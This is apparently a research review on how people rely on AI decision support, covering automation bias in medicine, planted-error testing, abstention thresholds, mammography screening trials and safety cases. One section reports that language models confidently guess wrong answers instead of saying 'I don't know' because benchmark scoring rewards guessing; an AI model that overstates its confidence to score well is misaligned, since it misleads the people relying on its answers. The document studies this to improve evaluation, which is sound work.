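| **Choosing what to do next (2026)** | | |
| Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but even the very experienced radiologists lost 37 percentage points of accuracy. The advanced residents may have done better because their task was easier. They read a description of the findings instead of judging an image, and the wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. Each group also had only 10 residents.

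The early-stage residents had some doubts about the wrong estimates. On a five-point scale, their median confidence was 3 for wrong estimates and 4 for right ones, while the advanced residents' medians were 1 and 5. Even so, when the AI gave a low risk for a malignant case, early-stage residents chose the right next step only 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the estimate was right.

Less experienced readers may also gain the most from good advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most with AI. Giving a tool only to experts would therefore avoid some of the harm but lose much of the benefit.

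Training in AI doesn't prevent people from following wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

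Physicians offered ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered recommendations with errors in three cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected scores only in those three cases, the difference there was about 28 points. The effect on physicians who read the wrong advice was probably larger, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

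The trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may come from the second group missing out on help rather than from wrong advice harming it. Other studies do show harm. In a study of 223 healthcare professionals described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below the level people achieved without AI. *From model failure to system harm* reports that systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points in a randomised study of 457 clinicians.

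### When people do catch errors

Error rates of 30% or 50% are much higher than most organisations would accept in a tool they use. Users might be less careful with a more accurate tool, but planted errors might be more convincing than natural ones. Studies of tools that make their own mistakes are therefore a useful comparison.

The best-known contrary case comes from child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers who take calls about suspected abuse or neglect see a risk score and decide whether the county should investigate. A software fault made the tool show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

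The call workers had other information, including what the caller had told them, which may have helped them notice scores that didn't fit. But the wrong scores weren't assigned at random, and although workers were less likely to follow them, they may not have caught most of them. The case shows that experienced staff can tell some good advice from bad at work, but it doesn't show that they can do so reliably.

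*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for cases that a court may decide because the defendant hasn't responded. Legal reviewers followed some incorrect recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more accuracy from correct advice than they lost from incorrect advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing the answer from an assistant that cites its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 instances, the physician's first answer was right and the assistant's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (65%).

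Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 instances when they thought none of the citations supported the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

Giving more weight to an answer with a supporting citation is sensible, because the assistant was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question thought a citation supported its answer, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But mistakes were also hardest to catch in this more accurate group. The citations may not have caused this, because a physician who finds a wrong answer convincing may also be more likely to judge that a citation supports it.

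### Trust that is too high or too low

The same person may trust an AI too much at one moment and too little at another. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether an assistant could correct for this by changing what it shows. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

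When doctors disagreed with the AI, those with high trust switched to a wrong diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 8% when trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected a correct diagnosis 68% of the time, compared with 40% otherwise. The correlation between trust and switching ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across the three versions of the experiment.

Srinivasan and Thomason found that people switch more often, on average, at moments of high trust. They averaged over everyone who gave the same trust rating, which removes most of the variation between individuals, so their result doesn't show that a trust rating predicts what a particular person will do. The result is therefore compatible with the average correlation of .15 that Patton found between trust and use.

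The researchers then changed what participants saw when trust was below 5 or above 8:

- At low trust, an explanation supporting the AI's answer reduced under-reliance by 13–31%.
- At high trust, reasons why the AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance by 10–23%.
- Making laypeople with high trust wait 10 seconds before answering also reduced over-reliance.
- Showing laypeople with low trust a message that the AI was thinking didn't help.

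Both types of explanation generally worked better when people saw them only at these moments. In one version, laypeople with high trust in an overconfident AI did worse when they saw counter-arguments every time than when they saw none.

The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Over-reliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and under-reliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. These comparisons are slightly uncertain because the approach could also affect who reached high or low trust.

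This method would be difficult to use at work because people rarely learn the right answer after every case, and few would want to rate their trust each time. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from earlier interactions, but their best method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's ratings.

In the experiment, the simulated AI's chance of being right also didn't depend on whether its last answer was right, so a few mistakes in a row were little help in predicting its next answer. Changes in trust can be more useful in practice, because several mistakes in a row may be a sign that a real tool has a fault. Software that responded by persuading users to trust it again could make them miss the fault.

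### Which remedies work?

Explanations can help or do harm. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three types of advice from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases, and the researchers did not correct the model's mistakes.

| | Little or no explanation | List of five possible diagnoses | Step-by-step explanation |
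|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the model's first choice was wrong | 25% | 35% | 20% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed the model when its diagnosis and explanation were right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed the model when both were wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the improvement with step-by-step explanations was statistically significant. Radiologists followed wrong advice just as often with a step-by-step explanation as with little or no explanation (last row), which gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' suggestion that these explanations help radiologists spot the model's errors. Some of the improvement probably came from the model, which was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Step-by-step explanations had no significant effect when the researchers looked only at cases in which the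 model's correctness was the same in every format.

The list of five diagnoses looks worse, perhaps because a list makes people less likely to think of diagnoses that aren't on it. But the model was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, and not always the same ones, so some of the difference could be due to the cases rather than the format.

Highlighting parts of an image doesn't seem to remove the harm from biased advice either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations of this kind failed to do so.

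Warnings about a particular case seem to work better than general ones. The students in the life-support simulation knew the aid could fail, but 43% still followed its first mistake. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a study in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told the system was unreliable.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a more specific warning with 72 physicians trained in using AI. ChatGPT-5.1 gave recommendations on six cases, and the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9).

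The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The traffic light gave users a second opinion as well as a reminder to be careful, because it was based on the average rating of three other language models. Other models may easily detect an error planted by a researcher but miss one they would have made themselves, so the benefit could be smaller with natural errors.

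People may defer less to AI advice if they make their own judgement before seeing it. In research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, both laypeople and physicians deferred more to AI when they saw its recommendation first. Recording people's initial judgements also makes over-reliance easier to measure.

People who decide before seeing the advice still sometimes follow it when it's wrong. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians answered first and still gave up a right answer in about a third of the instances where the assistant was wrong. Deciding first could also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, doctors did better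 with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

Most of these experiments tested wrong recommendations, so they provide less evidence about problems that a tool doesn't flag. An explanation or a traffic light attached to an alert can't help when there is no alert. Asking people to decide before they see the tool's output could help, because they have to examine the case before learning that the tool flagged nothing. But they then can't save time by skipping the cases it doesn't flag.

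### Testing whether users catch errors

A tool's error rate doesn't show how many of its mistakes will affect decisions. That also depends on the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that users reject:

mistakes that get through = error rate × (1 − detection rate).

Suppose a tool is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases and users catch 6 of those mistakes, so 4 get through. A new version is wrong in 5 of every 100 cases. If users still catch 60% of the mistakes, 2 get through, but if they catch 10%, an average of 4.5 get through. The new version lets fewer mistakes through only if users catch more than 20% of them.

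Detection could fall this far if users see fewer mistakes and become less watchful, or if the remaining mistakes are more convincing. None of these experiments shows how often a more accurate tool leads to worse decisions. But the results from Manzey and colleagues and from Chanda and colleagues are good reasons not to assume the detection rate will stay the same.

An acceptance criterion can therefore include a minimum detection rate. If an organisation accepts 2 uncaught mistakes per 100 cases, users must catch at least 80% of the mistakes of a tool with a 10% error rate, or 60% with a 5% error rate. The criterion also needs a limit on how often users reject correct advice, since a user who rejects all advice catches every mistake.

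Natural mistakes may be too rare to measure how often users follow wrong advice. In the running example, setting A is silent on 9,415 cases, 10 of which are real problems. A user who reviews 50 silent cases a day would see one of these about once every 19 working days. An organisation could instead mix mistakes from the tool's earlier tests with its correct outputs. These mistakes would be more realistic than invented ones, and they should include problems that the tool failed to flag.

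If users catch 80 of 100 planted mistakes, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, or more if a few users account for most of the results. If only 1% of cases contain a planted mistake, the test needs 10,000 cases to include 100 of them. Planting mistakes more often would reduce the number of cases needed, but it could also make users more alert and make the detection rate look too high.

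Planting errors during ordinary work could also keep users alert, as the early failure did in the life-support simulation. A hospital that did this would have to reveal each planted error before anyone acted on it.

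## Should a tool stay silent or show its confidence when it is unsure?

A developer can prevent some wrong advice by having the tool stay silent on the cases where it is most likely to be wrong. The tool then needs two thresholds: it tells the user that a case is probably fine if the score is below the lower one, warns of a probable problem if the score is above the upper one, and gives no advice in between. Silence suggests that a case is harmless when there is a single threshold, but here it means only that the score was inconclusive. A user who doesn't know this may treat the hardest cases as safe.

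### Where to put the two thresholds

The standard rule comes from a 1970 paper by Chow on pattern recognition. A classifier should decline to answer when every possible answer has a higher expected cost than leaving the case to a person. For a case with a calibrated probability p of being real, the expected costs are:

- p × C_miss if the tool calls the case fine
- (1 − p) × C_FA if the tool calls it a problem
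- C_person if the tool leaves it to a person, which covers the person's time and the harm from the person's own mistakes

Calling the case fine has a lower expected loss than asking a person when p, the probability of a problem, is below C_person ÷ C_miss. Calling it a problem has a lower expected loss than asking a person when p is above 1 − C_person ÷ C_FA. Between these two values, the tool should give no answer.

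Suppose a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, and asking a person is a fifth as bad as a false alarm. The thresholds are then 2% and 80%, and the tool should ask a person about cases that fall between them. If asking is half as bad as a false alarm, the thresholds are 5% and 50%. If it is about 0.91 times as bad, both thresholds are 9.1%, the same as under the one-threshold cost rule, and the tool should answer every case itself.

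Settings A and B from the running example can serve as the two thresholds. The tool would clear 9,415 cases, including 10 real ones, and flag 169, including 99 harmless ones. A person would judge the 416 cases in between, 20 of which are real. Suppose the person catches 15 of those 20 and wrongly flags 40 of the other 396. If a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, the total errors are equivalent to 289 false alarms, compared with 399 for setting B alone. Using both thresholds is therefore worthwhile if having a person judge a case is less than about a quarter as bad as a false alarm.

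Chow's rule is for a classifier that makes the decision itself. When a classifier only advises, a person usually judges every case anyway, so the choice depends on whether that person does better with weak advice or with none. Weak advice would never make an ideal user do worse. The reason to withhold it is that real users often follow wrong advice they would have rejected on the evidence alone.

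### Advice only on the clear cases

Germany's breast-screening programme has tried this design on a very large scale. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram independently, and if either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the PRAIM study, in which radiologists could read scans with software from the company Vara. The software tagged about 60% of scans as normal, applied a "safety net" to the most suspicious 1.5%, and gave no advice on the rest. If a radiologist judged a safety-net scan unsuspicious, the software showed an alert, marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

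The safety net appeared only after the radiologist had made a judgement, and Eisemann and colleagues expected this delay to limit over-reliance. The "normal" tag was visible from the start.

The study analysed 461,818 women whom 119 radiologists screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI group contained the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the software. Here is what the safety net did in that group:

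| | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Score above the safety-net threshold | 3,959 |
| Alert shown, because a radiologist had judged the scan unsuspicious | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

These 204 diagnoses make up 12% of the cancers found in the AI group, and about one in 11 second looks led to one of them. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the other radiologist might have caught some. Radiologists also rejected 1,156 alerts, and only later follow-up can show how many of the women in those cases had cancer.

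The comparison between women screened with and without AI is less certain, because the radiologists chose when to use the software and could see the "normal" tag on their worklist before choosing. Some read the tagged scans in Vara's software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because Vara's lacked features that help with suspicious scans. This left the control group with more suspicious scans. The researchers corrected for this imbalance by giving more weight to scans that could easily have ended up in either group, taking into account who read them and whether they had the tag.

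| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the AI group had 17.6% more cancers found (95% CI 5.7% to 30.8%) and slightly fewer recalls. Before adjustment, the AI group also had more cancers found, but its recall rate was 16% higher, so the conclusion about recalls depends on the adjustment. The researchers, some of whom worked for Vara, ran many checks on the adjustment. In one, they analysed a sham intervention that should have had no effect and found almost none.

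### What the "normal" tag did

Radiologists took a median of 16 seconds to read a scan tagged normal, 30 seconds for one without advice and 99 seconds for one in the safety net. The software recorded times only in the AI group, so nobody knows how much of the difference was due to the tag. Scans with no suspicious features are probably quicker to read even without the tag.

The tag was occasionally wrong. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged scans, or about one in 7,700. Radiologists in the control group, who couldn't see the tag, found 25 among 107,164 scans that the software would have tagged, or about one in 4,300. The tag may have made radiologists look less carefully, but a difference this size could just about be due to chance, and the two groups had different mixes of radiologists.

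Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may also prevent unnecessary recalls by reassuring radiologists. The raw counts don't support this, since radiologists recalled 1.2% of the women with tagged scans in the AI group and 1.1% of the equivalent women in the control group.

### Using the score to decide who reads the scan

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes Sweden's MASAI trial, which used AI to decide how many radiologists read each scan. Software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists could see the score throughout. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also turn on marks showing suspicious regions, but only after reading the scan without them. The software flagged roughly the top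 1% of scans as extra high risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Unlike PRAIM, MASAI was randomised. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. An earlier analysis, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), gives the workload figures. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

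| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. This is much stronger evidence than PRAIM's, because the radiologists didn't choose which women were in each group.

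The main acceptance criterion was that AI should lead to at most 20% more interval cancers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met the criterion. This shows that halving the readings for most women probably did no serious harm. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports the 12% as a reduction that AI achieved, but the confidence interval includes an increase, so the trial doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers.

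The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The trial calculated sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. Randomised groups this large should contain similar numbers of women with cancer, yet the AI group had 65 more diagnoses. AI presumably found some of the extra cancers earlier than the next screening would have. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those raises the measured sensitivity without helping anyone. The results from Hernström and colleagues are somewhat reassuring on this point, because most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones and there was no increase in the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer, which is the least likely to progress.

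Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores to make them less inclined to recall women whose scans scored low and more alert to cancer in scans that scored high. But the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the extra-high-risk group, despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false alarms. If they had recalled all 655, total recalls would have risen by about 400, or more than a third.

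The trial can't show which part of the design worked, because the AI group had the scores, the marks and the new division of readings together. Neither study compared withholding advice with showing it, so they also don't settle whether the tool in PRAIM should have withheld advice on unclear scans.

MASAI used one AI system and one make of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were mostly experienced. Sweden also recalls few women by international standards. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, adds in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial didn't evaluate long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness. Many Swedish regions have begun using AI in screening anyway, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

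### Leaving low-risk scans unread

A radiologist still looked at every scan in MASAI and PRAIM. Screening programmes could save more work by letting the software clear the lowest-scoring scans by itself.

PRAIM's figures allow a rough estimate of what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans in the AI group. Screening would have missed 20 of its 1,679 cancers and avoided 1,885 unnecessary recalls, or about 94 per missed cancer. At the average of 39 seconds per tagged scan, two radiologists spent about 168 hours on these scans for each cancer they found. However, if radiologists who couldn't see the tag would have found cancers at the control group's rate, the number missed would be 36 instead of 20.

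*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), a Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, tested the idea directly by processing scans from 31,301 women in two ways. In one, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, the software cleared the low-risk scans by itself and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The AI strategy reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women.

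It also raised recalls by 14.8% (95% CI 9.0% to 20.6%), which failed the trial's criterion for recalls. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the rates as 4.8% and 5.5%, but wrongly reports that they met the criterion. Eisemann and colleagues had estimated from the PRAIM data that leaving tagged scans unread would lower recalls by 15% compared with screening without AI. The two studies used different software and gave radiologists different kinds of help, so each result could be right for its own system. But the PRAIM estimate assumed that radiologists would treat the remaining scans exactly as before, and they might recall more women once they know that the easy scans have been removed.

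The Spanish strategy failed the criterion, but it wasn't necessarily worse overall. Per 1,000 women, it found one more cancer and recalled about six more women unnecessarily. Anyone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than six unnecessary recalls should prefer it, even without counting the work it saved. Both increases came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast, cancers found and recalls stayed about the same.

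### Choosing the threshold for unread scans

Developers often set this threshold to meet a target. One study in the systematic review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* used a threshold that would exclude about half of all scans. RSNA's *Semiautonomous Deep Learning Breast Cancer Rule-out System for Screening Mammography* describes a system with a threshold chosen to target 99% sensitivity. Neither target weighs missed cancers against work saved, or accounts for what radiologists would have found in the unread scans. A threshold may also need adjusting at a new site, as happened in the British study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

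Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, propose counting only the cancers that screening would lose because of the AI. They start with the cancers in the unread scans and leave out those that radiologists would have missed anyway. They then subtract any extra cancers that radiologists find in the scans they still read, since people may do better with fewer scans and a higher share of real cases:

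net extra misses = cancers left unread that radiologists would have caught − r × cancers that radiologists would have missed among the scans they still read,

where r is the share of those previously missed cancers that they now catch. The researchers applied this to 114,229 past mammograms from one American centre, 864 of them from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. An open-source model called Mirai scored each scan.

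| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans left unread | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Cancers among them that radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| Cancers that radiologists had missed among the other scans | 129 | 66 |
| Net extra misses if r is 30% | −9 | 121 |
| Unnecessary recalls avoided | 2,444 | 5,803 |

The lower threshold is roughly where the AI would cause no net increase in missed cancers if r is 30%. Bernstein and colleagues stress that the 30% is only an illustration and that nobody knows the true value. The lower threshold breaks even only if r is at least 23% (30 ÷ 129). The higher threshold can't break even, because even if radiologists caught all 66 of the other cancers, there would still be 75 more misses than before.

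MASAI provides a rough check on r. Raising sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% means catching about a quarter of the cancers that screening would otherwise have missed. That is slightly more than 23%, but MASAI's radiologists also had the software's marks, so an r of 23% seems optimistic for a tool that only removes scans.

The higher threshold maximises Youden's index, and Bernstein and colleagues call it mathematically optimal. It is optimal only if missing a cancer is as bad as reading 131 healthy scans, which is the weight the index implies when 0.76% of women have cancer. Reading 131 scans takes a radiologist a few hours and, at this centre's rates, leads to about nine unnecessary recalls. Few people would consider this as bad as missing a cancer.

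Bernstein and colleagues avoid weighing the two errors explicitly because they think such weights are hard to define and justify. They suggest that regulators could require no net increase in missed cancers. But this rule also implies a weight, since it treats one extra missed cancer as worse than any amount of saved work and any number of avoided recalls. A programme could instead compare what it gains by raising the threshold with the number of extra cancers it misses. Going from 0.05 to 0.20 misses 111 more cancers that radiologists had caught, and avoids about 30 unnecessary recalls and 400 readings for each of them. On these figures, the higher threshold looks not worthwhile unless radiologists are so scarce that many women would otherwise go without screening.

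### Showing how sure the tool is

A tool can label weak advice as weak instead of withholding it. In the running example, it could show red alerts for the 169 cases above setting B's threshold, of which 70 are real, and amber alerts for the 416 cases between the two thresholds, of which 20 are real. Staff with time for 200 checks could check every red alert and 31 of the amber ones, and catch about 71 real cases. If they checked 200 of setting A's ungraded alerts at random, they would catch about 31.

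Busy people seem to use a graded alarm to decide where to look first, which is simpler than working out how much weight a number deserves. Wiczorek and Manzey compared a graded alarm with a yes-or-no alarm in an experiment where people had a second task to do. With the graded alarm, people reported more trust, followed more alarms and did better at both tasks.

More precise information doesn't always help. Bartlett and McCarley's participants seem to have ignored the number showing how strong the aid's evidence was. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial did better with traffic lights, but the lights gave them a second opinion as well as a grade. A grade also has to be accurate, because a red alert that is right 5% of the time will mislead people more than an ungraded one.

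A tool can also show its overall record, for example that 15% of its alerts are right. Giving this as a natural frequency, 90 of every 585 alerts, may make it easier to understand and harder to confuse with sensitivity. Schuler compared predictive values with a frequency format in one analysis, then compared people who were given such information with people who were not. Those given the information adjusted their behaviour to the aid slightly faster.

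The benefit was small, probably because people learned after each trial whether the aid had been right and could work out its record for themselves. A stated PPV should be more useful to someone like a radiologist, who may wait months to find out whether an alert was right, but Schuler's experiments don't test that. The PPV also has to be calculated for the place where people use the tool. If the base rate is 10% instead of 1%, setting A's PPV is 67%, and a label that still shows 15% would lead users to ignore good alerts.

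Prediction sets are another way to show uncertainty. The model lists every answer it can't rule out, and the developer sets the cutoff for ruling answers out so that the list includes the right one in, say, 90% of cases. A long list means the model is unsure. For a tool that only sorts cases into "fine" and "problem", listing both is the same as giving no advice, so the method is another way of choosing two thresholds.

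The 90% is an average over all cases, which is a serious weakness when the condition is rare. If 1% of cases have the condition, a tool that always lists only "fine" is right 99% of the time but misses every case of it. Developers therefore have to set the rate separately for cases with the condition. Longer lists can mislead people too. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists usually followed the model when its fixed list of five diagnoses was wrong, although that list wasn't a prediction set. Developers should therefore test whether users still consider answers that aren't on the list.

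### When a language model should decline to answer

A language model can withhold advice by saying that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess instead because training and testing reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right on each of 100 questions will score about 20 if it guesses and 0 if it always answers "I don't know".

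Their remedy is to change how existing tests award points. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering gives an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. For a t of 50% the penalty is 1 point, for 75% it is 3 points and for 90% it is 9 points. With a penalty of 1, guessing on those 100 questions would now cost the model about 60 points.

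This is Chow's rule, except that the tool answers "I don't know" instead of leaving the case to a person. Kalai and colleagues want developers to build the penalty into the tests that already dominate rankings, because a separate test for made-up answers would do little if all the others still rewarded guessing.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, already runs a separate test that penalizes wrong answers. The benchmark, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A newer version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer, which corresponds to a t of 50%.

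Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined or only partly answered. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Leading models therefore differ more than tenfold in how often they give a wrong answer when they don't have the right one.

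A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Artificial Analysis lists LFM3-1.7B among the three lowest, at 8%. A model with a high rate can still get most of its answers right. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of questions correctly, so it must answer about 12% wrongly. That gives it a hallucination rate of about 57%, but only about 13% of its answers are wrong. Someone reading an answer needs to know this last figure, which is equivalent to one minus the PPV.

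Whether Fable 5.2 is better than a more cautious model depends on how bad a wrong answer is. The table compares Fable 5.2 with a hypothetical model that answers 50% of questions correctly and 2% wrongly, which gives it a hallucination rate of 4%.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Matching t | Score of Claude Fable 5.2 | Score of the cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 79 | 50 |
| 1 | 50% | 67 | 48 |
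| 3 | 75% | 43 | 44 |
| 9 | 90% | −29 | 32 |

The cautious model is better if a wrong answer does more than 2.9 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Fable 5.2 might decline more questions if its instructions stated a higher penalty for wrong answers, so a company choosing a model should test it with the penalty that fits the job. Declining also helps only if the model is more likely to be wrong on the questions it declines than on those it answers. Declining at random would remove right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

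The value of "I don't know" depends on what the user does next, although the scoring rule sets it at zero. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and declining is worth a points, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above (a + k)/(1 + k). For example, when a wrong answer loses 1 point, a lawyer who can quickly look up the answer elsewhere may find "I don't know" worth half a point because it prompts a search, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above 75%. For someone who has no other source and must act at once, getting no answer might be worth minus half a point, so the same model should answer whenever its confidence is above 25%.

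## How do regulators and safety cases set the pass mark?

After choosing a tool's thresholds, a developer still has to convince others, such as a regulator or a hospital board, that the tool is safe enough to use. The developer needs an acceptance criterion and a reason to believe that a tool meeting it will do little harm.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Standards in nuclear power and air traffic control already require one. The argument starts with a broad claim about the system and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence, such as a test result, can support directly. It also lists its assumptions, because the conclusion may fail if one of them is false.

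*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Developers first define the component's role and the hazards it could contribute to, then turn these into requirements for the model. The remaining four stages cover data, training, testing and deployment. If a test fails, developers may have to return to an earlier stage.

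Their main example is software that finds stop signs for a self-driving car. The hazard is that the car drives past a sign without stopping. Analysts decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver, and divide by the number of signs the car will pass. For example, if the limit were one missed sign per 1,000 miles and the car passed 200 signs in that distance, it could miss at most 0.5% of them. The camera takes many pictures of each sign, so the analysts also work out how many of these the software must get right, and from how far away, for the car to stop in time. The example ends with three requirements:

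- The software must detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames.
- It must report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Paterson and colleagues explain which factors lead to these figures but don't show the calculation. The second requirement looks loose by itself, because at ten frames a second, a 1% rate would mean a false stop sign about every ten seconds. That is tolerable only if the car's other software ignores isolated detections, so the safety case needs evidence about that software too.

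In the next stage, a single requirement replaces all three. The model must score at least 0.90 on mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a model finds and locates objects, in rain, fog and glare, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. A model could reach 0.90 by doing very well on one of the original requirements and failing another, so developers also have to show that the score they choose satisfies all three.

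AMLAS is for autonomous systems, so it includes little guidance on people who receive advice. Developers would most naturally account for these people in the first stage, where they describe the whole system and the component's role in it. A missed stop sign is less dangerous in a car that only warns its driver than in one that drives itself. If the analysts expect the driver to see most of the signs the software misses, they can accept a less accurate model, but the safety case then depends on that expectation.

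### From a safety objective to a confirmation threshold

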